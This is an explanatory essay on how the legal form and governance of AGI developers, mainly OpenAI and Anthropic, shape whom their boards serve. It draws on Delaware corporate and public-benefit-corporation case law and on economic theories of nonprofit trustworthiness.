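# Who AGI Developers Say They Serve: Stockholders, Members or Humanity

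## Owners, members or the public: the kinds of organisation that build AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. The organisations trying to build it include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the large technology companies Google and Meta. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are ordinary stock companies. Anthropic is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. OpenAI is the same kind of company, but a nonprofit foundation appoints its board. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they work for the benefit of humanity, and both have built unusual structures around that aim. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, claimed that OpenAI has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

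An AGI developer's legal form does little to settle its claim about whom it serves, since two organisations with the same form can differ greatly in who controls them and who receives the money.

### Surplus, control and purpose

Organisations can be compared by who receives their surplus, who holds control rights, and what purpose their founding documents state. The surplus is the money left after an organisation has paid its costs. Control rights are the powers to appoint and remove directors, vote on major changes and amend the founding documents.

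The distinction between surplus and control comes from the economics of the firm. In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, the Yale law professor Hansmann (2006) defines a firm's owners as the people who have both the right to control it and the right to its surplus. People who control a firm but have no claim on its earnings have little incentive to run it efficiently, so most firms have owners. These owners nearly always deal with the firm in some other way too, as suppliers, customers, workers or providers of capital. A farm marketing cooperative commonly gives its members votes and earnings in proportion to the crops they supply. An ordinary stock company gives its stockholders votes and earnings in proportion to the capital they supply, so Hansmann describes it as a cooperative of capital.

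A company's purpose is separate from its ownership. Two companies with the same stockholders can write different aims into their charters, and pursuing those aims may cost the stockholders money.

In a stockholder-focused company, the stockholders choose the directors, who run it for the stockholders' financial benefit. The same people therefore control the company and receive its surplus. The duties directors owe stockholders are limited to stockholders of the specific company they serve, as the Delaware judge Laster (2024) explained in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* when dismissing a suit against Meta's directors.

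A private club is an organisation controlled by a closed group that chooses its own members and runs the organisation mainly for its own benefit or according to its own judgement. No company registers as a private club, so identifying one requires looking at who decides which members to admit. Some of the member-owned businesses that Hansmann describes come close. Brokers and dealers long owned the stock exchanges on which they traded, because an exchange owned by others could have used its market power against them. Bank of America sold the Visa card system to the banks that issued its cards, after those banks grew wary of depending on a competitor. These groups ran the business to protect themselves financially. In other private clubs, the insiders take little or no money but decide everything according to their own judgement. A group of founders convinced that they know what is good for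 humanity could run an AGI developer in this way.

A mission-driven organisation has founding documents that name a purpose other than the gain of its owners or members. The definition does not specify who appoints the directors or who gets paid, so a mission-driven organisation can be a private club or pay large profits to stockholders.

### The legal forms

A nonprofit is an organisation with no owners that may not distribute its surplus to those who control it, though it may pay its managers salaries. Hwang and Lund (2025) point out in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that nonprofits can and often do make a profit, which they generally put back into their work.

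A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This requirement comes from the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the statute of the US state where OpenAI's foundation and company are both incorporated. Under the statute, the benefit can be artistic, religious, scientific or of several other kinds, and it need reach only one category of people or communities. A company that committed to supporting the theatres of a single town could presumably qualify. Founders who name humanity as their PBC's beneficiary therefore do so by choice.

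*Fiduciary Duty*, a glossary entry from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, defines a fiduciary duty as a legal responsibility to act solely in the best interest of another party. Trustees owe this duty to the beneficiaries of a trust. The directors of a Delaware company owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*.

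Shares with unequal votes let some holders cast more votes per share than others. Suppose a company has 100 shares. Its founders keep ten, with ten votes each, and the public buys the other 90, with one vote each. The founders then have 100 votes to the public's 90, so they can win every ordinary election of directors although they are entitled to only a tenth of the surplus.

### Where form and control part ways

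Alphabet and Meta both have share classes of this sort, which let their founders keep their voting power after the companies listed on the stock market. A group of institutions can keep control in the same way. MasterCard's member banks had owned it collectively from the start. When it sold stock to the public in 2006, investors gained a claim on its earnings, but Hansmann notes that the banks kept voting control.

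Stockholders can also lose control of a company when none of them holds a large block of shares. Hansmann writes that when a listed company has very many small holders, they may in practice use their right to elect directors so feebly that the management is "effectively self-appointing". Hwang and Lund quote Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who warned in 1932 that managers could become "a self-perpetuating body" while owning a negligible part of the company. Hansmann still counts the scattered stockholders as owners, because they keep the formal right to replace the board and could one day use it.

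A nonprofit lacks even that reserve power, because it has no stockholders to vote out the board, which typically fills its own vacancies. State attorneys general are officially responsible for supervising nonprofits, but Hwang and Lund say that their offices generally lack the resources and incentives to do it carefully. A board that chooses its own members is a private club if it also follows its own preferences instead of the purpose in its documents, and outsiders will often find it hard to tell which it is following.

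Hybrids are more common than one might expect. Hwang and Lund use the term "nonprofit enterprise" for a nonprofit, or a related charitable body such as a trust, that gets most of its income from business, whether it runs the business itself or controls a company that does. Their list includes the brewer Carlsberg, the watchmaker Rolex and the furniture seller IKEA. The Carlsberg Foundation holds the controlling interest in the brewery and spends its dividends on basic research, so both its control and a good part of the brewery's profits serve the foundation's purpose.

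Hwang and Lund open their essay with Anthropic as another example, but the label fits only in part. Anthropic is a PBC with stockholders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic therefore resembles Carlsberg in control and purpose, but its surplus belongs to its stockholders. Members of the public have been able to buy the stock since November 2026.

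OpenAI has separated surplus from control in two ways. Under its earlier structure, it promised Microsoft a share of future profits, capped at 100 times the initial investment, but gave it no seat on the nonprofit's board, even after Microsoft put in more than $13 billion. Since October 2025, the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, has held about 26% of the stock of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. Microsoft holds about 27%. These figures come from Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, who concludes that the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. That conclusion seems to confuse surplus with control, since Ebrahim also reports that the Foundation appoints every member of the company's board, a power Microsoft lacks despite its slightly larger stake. The 26% is better read as the Foundation's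 share of the surplus.

Ebrahim also observed that in early 2026 all but one of OpenAI's directors sat on both the Foundation's board and the company's, and found it hard to see how they could oversee themselves. The right to appoint the company's whole board gives the Foundation strong control, but it offers the public little protection if the two boards have nearly the same members.

### Why AGI raises the stakes

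For most products, these distinctions mainly interest investors and lawyers. A customer who dislikes a sofa can buy the next one from another company, and a stockholder who dislikes the furniture company's management can sell their shares. The people with the most at stake can usually do one or the other.

AGI would affect many people who are neither owners nor members of the organisation that builds it. An office worker can lose their job to an AI system that their employer bought and they never used. A writer's books can help train a model without the writer's knowledge. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) describes a business in which the world's population is "both resource and customer". People supply the text and images for free, often unknowingly, and companies then sell access to the resulting models. The paper also recounts how Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer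 of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He worried about misinformation, lost jobs, autonomous weapons and, eventually, AI that escapes control and threatens humanity, all of which could harm people who have never had an account with an AI company.

The possible gains spread just as widely. The OpenAI Foundation has said it will fund work to cure diseases, and a patient could benefit from such a cure without owning OpenAI stock or paying for ChatGPT.

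The usual economic account of ownership leaves out losses to bystanders. In Hansmann's theory, the efficient owners are the group that keeps total costs lowest for all of the firm's "patrons" combined, and a patron is someone who has a contract with the firm. Societies normally protect bystanders through regulation and the courts. There would be a good case for doing the same here, and paying less attention to company charters, if public rules kept pace with the technology. To the extent that they lag, a great deal depends on who holds the control rights and what the governing documents oblige them to consider.

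*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* suggests that one or more corporations should develop AGI with stockholders from all over the world, under stronger corporate governance and within a framework set by government. It argues that this would be more inclusive and practical than a state project modelled on the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, especially if AGI arrives soon. Wide stockholding would spread the profits, at least among people with money to invest, but it would do less to spread control. Stockholders vote in proportion to their shares, and Hansmann expects the votes of millions of small holders to count for little. Their control would therefore depend almost entirely on the promised improvements in governance.

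A reader commenting on the *Open Global Investment* post raised a different objection, that the plan would seem to legitimise outsized influence or wealth for the founders and early investors of AGI companies. The commenter had once turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion. Anthropic's value has since grown more than a thousandfold, which makes the objection stronger now than when the commenter raised it.

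### From research lab to stock market

Government agencies, above all the US Department of Defense, funded much of the early research in AI, and venture capital later took over much of that funding. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a small nonprofit research lab whose founders said it would not need to earn a financial return. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns to raise the money that large models require, and Microsoft invested an initial $1 billion. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021. A funding round in late 2024 valued OpenAI at $157 billion, on terms that would turn the new money into debt unless the company restructured. It restructured in October 2025, after making commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware (the restructuring agreements), and by early 2026 its valuation had passed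 $500 billion. Anthropic overtook it, with a valuation of $965 billion in late May 2026, according to a news report on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list on the stock market, in the largest initial public offering on record. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) puts its value at the end of that day at $1.3 trillion, while ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts it at roughly $1.75 trillion.

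## What the law requires of directors under each legal form

Control rights matter mostly because they determine who sits on the board, and the law limits what those directors may do. For example, a board might have to choose between releasing a powerful new AI system now and holding it back for six months of safety work. Waiting would cost the company's stockholders $10 billion but spare people outside the company an expected $30 billion of harm, a net gain of $20 billion. The company's legal form determines whether the directors may choose the delay, whether they must, and who could sue them over it.

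Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated. Delaware judges distinguish what directors ought to do (the standard of conduct) from the test a court applies when someone sues (the standard of review). The second standard is usually much easier to meet, so directors can fall short of their duty without losing a lawsuit.

### Ordinary companies

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to maximise its long-term value for its stockholders. Lawyers call this stockholder primacy. Directors may spend money on staff, customers or the public only as a means to that end.

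The best-known case is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919). In 1916 Henry Ford, who owned most of the Ford Motor Company, stopped its special dividends although it had a large surplus. He wanted to spend the money on expansion, cheaper cars and more jobs, and gave the impression that he thought the company had already made too much profit. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the stock, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. It refused to stop the expansion, however, saying that judges are not business experts. The law professor Eric Talley said in Fortune (2022) that directors have a lot of discretion over how to maximise returns but little over whether to do so.

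Delaware's closest equivalent concerned the classified-advertising site craigslist. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010) described craigslist as a for-profit company that operated largely as a community service. Nearly all its advertisements were free, and it charged only for job postings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, who ran it, held most of the stock, and eBay had bought 28.4%. After eBay launched a rival site in 2007, Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a "rights plan" that stopped eBay from buying more shares and made it hard to sell the ones it had. They said they wanted to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. Chandler cancelled the plan, holding that directors who choose a for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders.

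The ruling is narrower than that sentence suggests. Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for more of its listings, and he accepted that Newmark and Buckmaster could keep the site as it was while they held a majority. He also upheld a change to board elections that took away eBay's guaranteed seat. He struck down the rights plan largely because Newmark and Buckmaster, like Ford, openly said they did not aim to enrich stockholders. An article in the law review *AUBLR Volume 2 Issue 1* notes that the defendants in both cases made no serious attempt to link their decisions to stockholders' benefit.

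The business judgment rule largely protects directors who try to serve the company. A court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A plaintiff can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that most of the directors had a personal interest in the decision. Otherwise the court will uphold any decision that it can attribute to a rational business purpose.

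An ordinary board could therefore probably delay the AI system if it gave the right reasons. Suppose the $10 billion is the profit from six months of missed sales. An early release might bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost customers. If the directors rationally believe that these would cost the company at least $10 billion, a third of the $30 billion of harm, they can justify the delay financially, and a court would not check their arithmetic. But suppose the $10 billion already accounts for those costs, and the minutes show that the directors accepted the loss purely for the public's sake. They would then be in roughly the same position as Newmark and Buckmaster, and any stockholder could sue.

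An ordinary board does not have to delay a release unless the release would break the law. People outside the company might be able to claim damages after being harmed, but they could not challenge the decision as a breach of the directors' duties.

The plaintiff in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the suit against Meta's directors, argued that directors who serve their stockholders should count the damage their decisions do to the wider economy. Most of Meta's public stockholders also own shares in many other companies, so a decision that earns Meta money may leave them poorer if it harms those companies. On this argument, a board facing the delay would often have to choose it. Laster accepted that companies can profit by harming others, as a factory does when it pollutes, but held that Delaware's courts have always treated stockholders as investors in one company. He added that founders who want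 a different rule can write it into the charter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024) concludes that Delaware companies can either follow the default rule, which puts stockholders first, or opt out of it.

Directors of an ordinary corporation lose most of their discretion when they sell control of it. In 1985 the board of the cosmetics maker Revlon was fighting a takeover by Pantry Pride. It agreed to sell to a friendlier buyer, Forstmann Little, partly because Forstmann promised to protect the holders of Revlon's debt, even though Pantry Pride was offering stockholders more. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986) that once a sale had become inevitable, the directors had to get stockholders the best price. Courts also apply "enhanced scrutiny" to such sales, which means they check whether the directors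 acted reasonably and not just rationally. The board of an ordinary AI company that was up for sale could not choose a lower cash bid on the grounds that the bidder seemed more careful.

### Closed companies

Chandler remarked that if Newmark and Buckmaster had been craigslist's only stockholders, no one would have objected. A company with a handful of owners can escape stockholder primacy if they all agree. Fortune similarly wrote of Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter that, as sole owner, he could do more or less anything with the company, although the banks lending up to $25.5 billion for the deal would expect repayment with interest.

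Founders who want a firmer arrangement can choose a legal form that lets them set duties by contract. Delaware lets the members of a limited liability company (LLC), or the partners in a limited partnership, restrict or remove fiduciary duties in their written agreement. They cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which stops one party from exploiting gaps in the contract to deprive the others of what they bargained for. Laster describes a partnership whose agreement had removed all fiduciary duties. When an investor challenged a deal in which the people in charge had a personal interest, the court held that the agreement required only a subjective belief that the deal was in the partnership's best interest.

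Corporations have less freedom to set their own rules for directors. A corporate charter can redirect directors' duties, and it can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

A contract can add duties as well as remove them. An LLC agreement could require managers to put human safety ahead of profit. They would then have to delay the AI system, and any member could sue if they did not. But the members could normally amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. If a private club took this form, only its members could enforce the promise they had made, and they could agree to drop it at any time.

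### Public benefit corporations

Delaware created the PBC in 2013. Ordinary company law applies to it except where sections 361 to 368 of the code, which are specific to PBCs, provide otherwise. The heading of the charter must identify the company as a PBC.

Section 365 replaces stockholder primacy with a duty to balance stockholders' interests, affected people's interests and public benefit, but it does not specify how to weigh or rank them. A PBC's board may delay the AI system and openly record that it did so for outsiders' sake, which an ordinary board could not safely do. The PBC's board may also release the system, because although it must consider the $30 billion of harm, it need not give a dollar of harm to outsiders the same weight as a dollar of profit.

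The same section protects directors in several ways. They owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people stand to gain from the public benefit or be harmed by the company's conduct. They satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not ordinarily count as a conflict of interest, so a director who owns a lot of it can vote against the delay. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict who fail to balance at all do not act in bad faith under the rules on damages and indemnity.

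Delaware's courts first ruled on these duties in July 2026. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026) dismissed a suit over MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower was short of cash and about to breach the terms of its loans. Two of its lenders offered $20 million, with an option to turn nearly $109 million of existing debt into stock. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the previous funding round, and the lenders' combined stake would rise from about a quarter to nearly 85%. Stockholders with more than half of the shares objected in writing and asked for a vote, but a committee of three disinterested directors approved the deal without one.

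Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price when they sell control, because that duty would contradict their duty to balance. Cook left open whether a court might still ask if they had balanced reasonably, because the plaintiffs could not overcome the statute's protection. They conceded that the committee was disinterested. They complained only that it had not searched hard enough for a better deal, which concerned stockholders' money and neither of the other two interests that directors must balance. Cook also read the "sound judgment" test as ruling out only deals in which a company gets essentially nothing, and MPower had received cash that it badly needed.

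One passage in Cook's opinion could make the directors' duty to balance three interests very hard to enforce. Cook wrote that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting that directors failed to inform themselves about those interests. In *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), the law firm Sidley takes this to mean a failure on all three. On that reading, a board that carefully studied its profits but never considered the public would be safe, a result the legislature can hardly have intended. A later court may well treat the passage as a reply to a complaint that was only about price. Cook also pointed out that the plaintiffs had never used their right to inspect the company's records, so a better-prepared stockholder might get further.

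Lawyers who advise boards have mostly welcomed the decision. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco expect informed and disinterested PBC boards to enjoy "significant protection and flexibility". The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) agrees that the protection is substantial but warns that PBC status is "not a free pass" and advises directors to keep a clear record of the interests they considered. Weil, another law firm, counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to, so more cases will probably follow.

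Only stockholders can sue over the directors' balancing, and under section 367 the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company's shares are listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. Bhuiyan puts Anthropic's value after its first day of trading at $1.3 trillion. At that value, a 2% stake would cost $26 billion, but plaintiffs need only $2 million worth, about 0.00015% of the company. A small foundation could now buy enough shares to sue Anthropic over its balancing. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so at a valuation of $500 billion, plaintiffs would need to own $10 billion worth.

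This rule gives the people who lose money from the delay the power to challenge it. An investor who bought shares to defend the public could challenge a release, but would have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, not just that they preferred profit.

Such an investor could find some evidence in the benefit report. At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement of the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The Delaware Code does not require the report to be annual, public or checked by an outsider, although Ebrahim describes it as annual and public. A company can commit to all three in its charter or bylaws. The board picks the standards, so it can choose ones it expects to meet.

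A PBC can give up its status more easily now than when the form was new. The 2013 statute required a two-thirds vote of stockholders to drop it, but the legislature repealed the special voting rules in 2020. Now the board can propose an ordinary charter amendment, which passes if holders of a majority of the outstanding votes approve it. The directors would presumably have to balance the three interests before proposing it. A company can set a higher threshold in its own charter. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. If they all opposed dropping the status, an ordinary vote to do so could not succeed.

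### Does PBC status bind anyone?

Critics of the form think it leaves directors to judge their own performance. Ebrahim objects that the board decides how to weigh the interests and what to report about the company's benefits and harms. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) cites experts who find that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, and doubts that people immersed in Silicon Valley would know how to measure that benefit.

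Defenders of public benefit corporation (PBC) status mostly do not claim that it forces directors to do anything. Rick Alexander, who runs the advocacy group The Shareholder Commons and urged Musk to turn Twitter into a PBC, called the form "an enabler" in an interview with Kerber. On this view, the form is valuable because it lets directors turn down money.

Elon Musk offered $54.20 a share for Twitter in 2022, about $44 billion in all. *Stakeholder Amnesia in M&A Deals* (Petrucci and Subramanian, 2024) recounts that Twitter had pursued many goals for the benefit of people other than its stockholders, but that its board overlooked them when it negotiated the sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in an article by Ortutay that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square. His reason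 was that the offer was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could legally have refused the same offer.

An ordinary Delaware board may refuse any offer for the company, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Twitter Board Bears Personal Responsibility for a Bad Outcome*. Experts in RNZ's *Twitter exploring a sale would make free speech an afterthought* explain that price becomes the overriding concern only once the board begins a sale. Twitter's directors could have turned Musk down at the start by saying they expected the shares to be worth more in the long run.

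To refuse the offer for their stockholders' sake, Twitter's directors would have had to believe that the shares would eventually be worth more than $54.20. The Blue Sky article also lists harm to the community as a reason to refuse, but after *eBay v. Newmark* that looks risky unless the harm would eventually reach the stockholders. Directors who conceded that the shares would never be worth $54.20, and refused for the sake of Twitter's users, would have been openly sacrificing their stockholders' money. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have given their real reason. Once a sale had begun, they could also have chosen a lower bidder whom they trusted more. *Drakes Landing* now supports both conclusions, although it is a trial court's decision and Delaware's Supreme Court could still disagree.

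If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors might well still have sold to Musk. They would have had to consider the users' interests, but could then have decided that the price mattered more. If they had refused, stockholders who wanted the money could have voted them out at later elections, since a PBC's stockholders elect its board unless the charter provides otherwise. In *Drakes Landing*, the statute protected directors who handed control to two lenders over the objections of most stockholders, and nobody had to show that any student was better off.

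The critics therefore seem right that the status obliges directors to do very little, and the defenders seem right that it frees them from an obligation to stockholders that matters most when a great deal of money is on offer. Whether directors use that freedom depends a lot on who appoints them. In *Berkeley Law professor* (2026), Gadinis argues that even good appointments are not enough, because Anthropic's governance can protect its promise but cannot fulfil it without clear principles and honest reporting of failures.

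### Nonprofits and the attorney general

The directors of a charitable nonprofit owe their duty to its purpose and have no stockholders' returns to weigh against it. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. Section 363 of the PBC statute also bars a nonprofit without stock from merging with a PBC, which prevents charitable assets from passing to investors that way.

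If a nonprofit whose purpose was to benefit humanity had built the AI system itself, the $10 billion would be its own lost income, and would matter only for the good the money could have done. The board could certainly delay the release, and would be closer to being required to than the board of an ordinary company or a PBC. It might still argue for release on the grounds that the money would pay for research worth more than $30 billion to humanity, and the court in *Oberly* gave charity directors much the same deference on such judgements as company directors receive. A charity with a narrower purpose, such as preventing accidents with AI, would have less room to argue this and could hardly justify the release.

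When a nonprofit controls a company that has outside investors, other stockholders bear much of the loss. The OpenAI Foundation, with its 26% stake, would bear about $2.6 billion of the $10 billion loss, and Microsoft, employees and other stockholders would bear the rest. The company's board would decide under the PBC statute, subject to a special rule that OpenAI's restructuring agreements set for safety decisions.

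The named beneficiaries of a private trust can sue a trustee who cheats them, but a charity serves an indefinite public, and its directors might spend much of their time in court if every member of that public could sue. The law therefore leaves enforcement to the state attorney general, who can investigate a charity, sue to recover misused assets and contest the terms of its conversion to a for-profit company. When the California health insurer Health Net converted in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a nonprofit foundation, as Ebrahim recounts.

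The few others who can sue in California include the nonprofit's own directors, officers and members, anyone with a property or contractual interest in the charitable assets, and anyone the attorney general permits to sue. Whether donors can sue is less certain, and was one of the issues in Musk's suit against OpenAI. A charity's purpose of benefiting humanity does not by itself give people whom the AI system would harm a right to sue over the directors' duty.

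The public's protection therefore depends largely on state attorneys general. Hwang and Lund consider their oversight weak, and normally nobody can compel them to bring a case. Voters in California and Delaware can replace their attorneys general, but most of the people OpenAI promises to benefit live elsewhere.

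## Economic theory: when legal form gives a reason for trust

Economists have found a reason to trust some nonprofits more than companies, even where the law is hard to enforce. An organisation's legal form affects how much its leaders stand to gain by breaking a promise, and leaders with little to gain may keep their promises without supervision.

### Contract failure

The best-known argument of this kind is the theory of contract failure, which Hansmann published in the Yale Law Journal in 1980. A contract is of little use to buyers who cannot tell whether the seller has kept it. Hwang and Lund point out that patients often need a hospital in an emergency, when they can hardly shop around. Relatives who pay for a nursing home may see the resident for only a few hours a week. A for-profit home that skimps on care can pass the savings to its owners. A nonprofit's managers are not allowed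 to pay the savings to themselves, so they have less reason to skimp, and families can take the legal form as some assurance of quality.

In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001), the Harvard economists Glaeser and Shleifer cite evidence that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives than nonprofit ones. Sedatives are a cheap way to keep patients calm, and a visitor could easily mistake a sedated patient for a contented one.

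Buyers of AI face a similar problem. A law firm can test how well a model drafts contracts, but it has little way of knowing whether the developer rushed the safety tests.

However, the theory applies best to donors, such as someone who pays for meals in a distant refugee camp and never sees them. In a 1981 reply to a critic, Hansmann stressed that contract failure is much weaker for nonprofits that sell services than for those that rely on donations. Ira Ellman went further in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982) and argued that the idea should apply only to donors. OpenAI fitted the theory fairly well as a small nonprofit lab with no need to earn a return, but it fits less well now that its money comes from customers and investors.

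### A model of cheating

Glaeser and Shleifer turned Hansmann's idea into a mathematical model. A founder chooses a legal form, then sells a product, and only afterwards decides how good to make it. No court can verify the quality, so a disappointed customer cannot sue. In the published model the founder chooses from a continuous range of quality, but a yes-or-no choice is enough to show the main idea. The manager cheats when

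d × G > c

Here G is the money that cheating brings in, d is the share of that money's value that the manager can personally enjoy, and c is the harm cheating does to the manager's reputation or conscience.

Suppose G is 100 and c is 60. An owner keeps all the money, so d is 1, and the owner cheats because 100 is more than 60. A nonprofit manager cannot take the money home but can spend it on a better office, longer holidays or a lighter workload. These perks are worth less than cash, because someone with cash could buy most of them but would often prefer something else. If they are worth 40% as much, d is 0.4. The manager then gains only 40 from cheating, which is less than 60, so the manager stays honest.

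Now raise G to 10,000 and leave everything else alone. The owner gains 10,000 and the nonprofit manager 4,000, so both cheat.

With these numbers, the legal form makes a difference only when the gain is between 60 and 150. An owner would turn down a smaller gain anyway, and even a nonprofit manager would take a larger one. The upper limit is c divided by d, so a nonprofit manager with a d of 0.4 can turn down a gain two and a half times as large as an equally scrupulous owner could. If c were 5,000, the nonprofit manager would turn down the 10,000 and the owner would still take it. The ban on distributing profit therefore strengthens the effect of scruples that managers already have, but has no effect on managers who have none.

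Even a selfish founder may choose to run a nonprofit, because customers who expect better quality from a nonprofit will pay more. But the founder has to take the profits as perks rather than cash, a sacrifice that grows with the profits, so Glaeser and Shleifer expect very profitable firms not to be nonprofits. They also expect founders who care a lot about quality to choose the nonprofit form more often. If so, customers could learn something about a founder's character from that choice.

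*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, rejects most of this. It argues that poor work saves effort as well as money, and that a nonprofit manager can enjoy the extra leisure as much as anyone, so managers of both kinds would cheat. The disagreement seems to be about the size of c. If c is zero, any gain is enough to tempt managers, and a ban that only shrinks the gain is useless. If most managers have some conscience or some reputation to lose, c is above zero for them and the ban should stop some of the cheating, though less than the original model implies.

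The article is more persuasive about what the choice of form reveals. Untrustworthy founders can set up nonprofits too, and the article argues that those who are also inefficient give up even less by doing so, presumably because they had little profit to lose. Glaeser has also written that tax advantages are central to many nonprofits, and a founder who wants a tax exemption need not be especially honest. *Agents Without Principals* points out that the form also can't help anyone choose between two nonprofits. If every AGI developer had been a nonprofit, the public would still have had to work out which one to trust.

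The ban also has a drawback. A note from SIOE, a society for institutional economics, explains that managers with little incentive to cheat also have little incentive to control costs. *Agents Without Principals* adds that the resulting waste could cost customers more than an owner's profits would have.

Evidence from foundation-owned companies suggests that the waste is often tolerable. Hwang and Lund cite figures from Denmark, where foundation-owned companies such as Carlsberg account for more than 70% of the stock market's value. They doubt that contract failure explains this, since drinkers can judge a beer for themselves. They think a sincere purpose takes the place of stockholders' supervision. It gives managers a goal, motivates staff, and gives employees and customers a standard to hold the organisation to. In the model, purpose raises c. The Danish figures show that such companies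 can prosper without ordinary stockholder control, but a company can succeed commercially without doing much for its foundation's purpose.

Some organisations pursue a social aim without a ban on distributing profit. *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026) gives the examples of Compartamos and BancoSol, for-profit lenders that have played a large part in widening access to capital in developing countries. Organisations can evidently do useful work without the ban. But lending is an easier case than AI safety, because a borrower can at least see the terms of a loan before signing.

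### When the prize is AGI

The gain from cutting corners on AGI could be far larger than anything a nursing home could save on staff. Anthropic is already worth more than $1 trillion, and a company that reached AGI first might be worth many times that. If d is fixed at 0.4, few people would have scruples strong enough to forgo such a large gain.

But d may fall as perks increase. When Glaeser and Shleifer extend their model to donors, they assume that each extra dollar of perks is worth less than the one before. A manager can use only so many offices and holidays. If perks could never be worth more than 50 to a manager, a c of 60 would be enough to prevent cheating, however much money was involved. A strict nonprofit might then be safer than the example with 10,000 suggests.

 

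But AI researchers may want more than offices and holidays. Someone whose ambition is to build AGI may want a larger computing cluster more than a yacht, and a nonprofit is allowed to buy the cluster. The desire for computing power also takes much longer to satisfy than the desire for a good office.

Founders may also be able to escape the ban by converting the organisation to a for-profit. Glaeser and Shleifer note that the nonprofit form is a valuable commitment only if the founder cannot do this and keep the profits. They thought in 2001 that US law made the commitment fairly credible, because it restricts what happens to a nonprofit's assets on conversion. The temptation to convert is still greatest when profits are greatest, which is also when the public most needs the ban to hold. OpenAI's restructuring fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence for the theory, because OpenAI also needed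 outside capital and the Foundation kept control of the board.

The ban covers only money, so it is less effective when cheating also brings power or fame. Suppose that cheating brings in 100 in cash, as before, along with influence that the manager values at 30. The ban reduces the value of the cash to 40 but leaves the influence at 30. The total of 70 exceeds the cost of 60, so the nonprofit manager now cheats. The first organisation to build AGI might gain influence over governments and armies, and its leaders might gain lasting fame, all of which they could enjoy on a modest salary. Enough power might also reduce c, since a leader whom nobody can punish has less reason to worry about reputation.

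Glaeser and Shleifer describe other ways to restrain managers. Religious orders that limit their members' consumption run many schools and hospitals, and nonprofits often fill their boards with donors or with people who have little interest in perks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust applies a similar idea to a for-profit company. Its trustees have no financial stake, so they gain almost no money from the company's profits, but they could come to enjoy influence as a perk, and the executives they oversee can still own stock.

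In most markets, reputation and competition protect customers but not bystanders. A founder who makes a credible promise to customers can charge higher prices, and one who makes it to donors can raise more money, but a promise to people who never pay brings in nothing directly. It might still help the founder recruit idealistic researchers or keep regulators friendly. Without such indirect benefits, the market would probably produce fewer binding promises to humanity than humanity would want.

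### Clubs and the people outside them

Members of a private club own what they use, so no outside seller has a reason to cheat them, but this ownership does not protect people outside the club.

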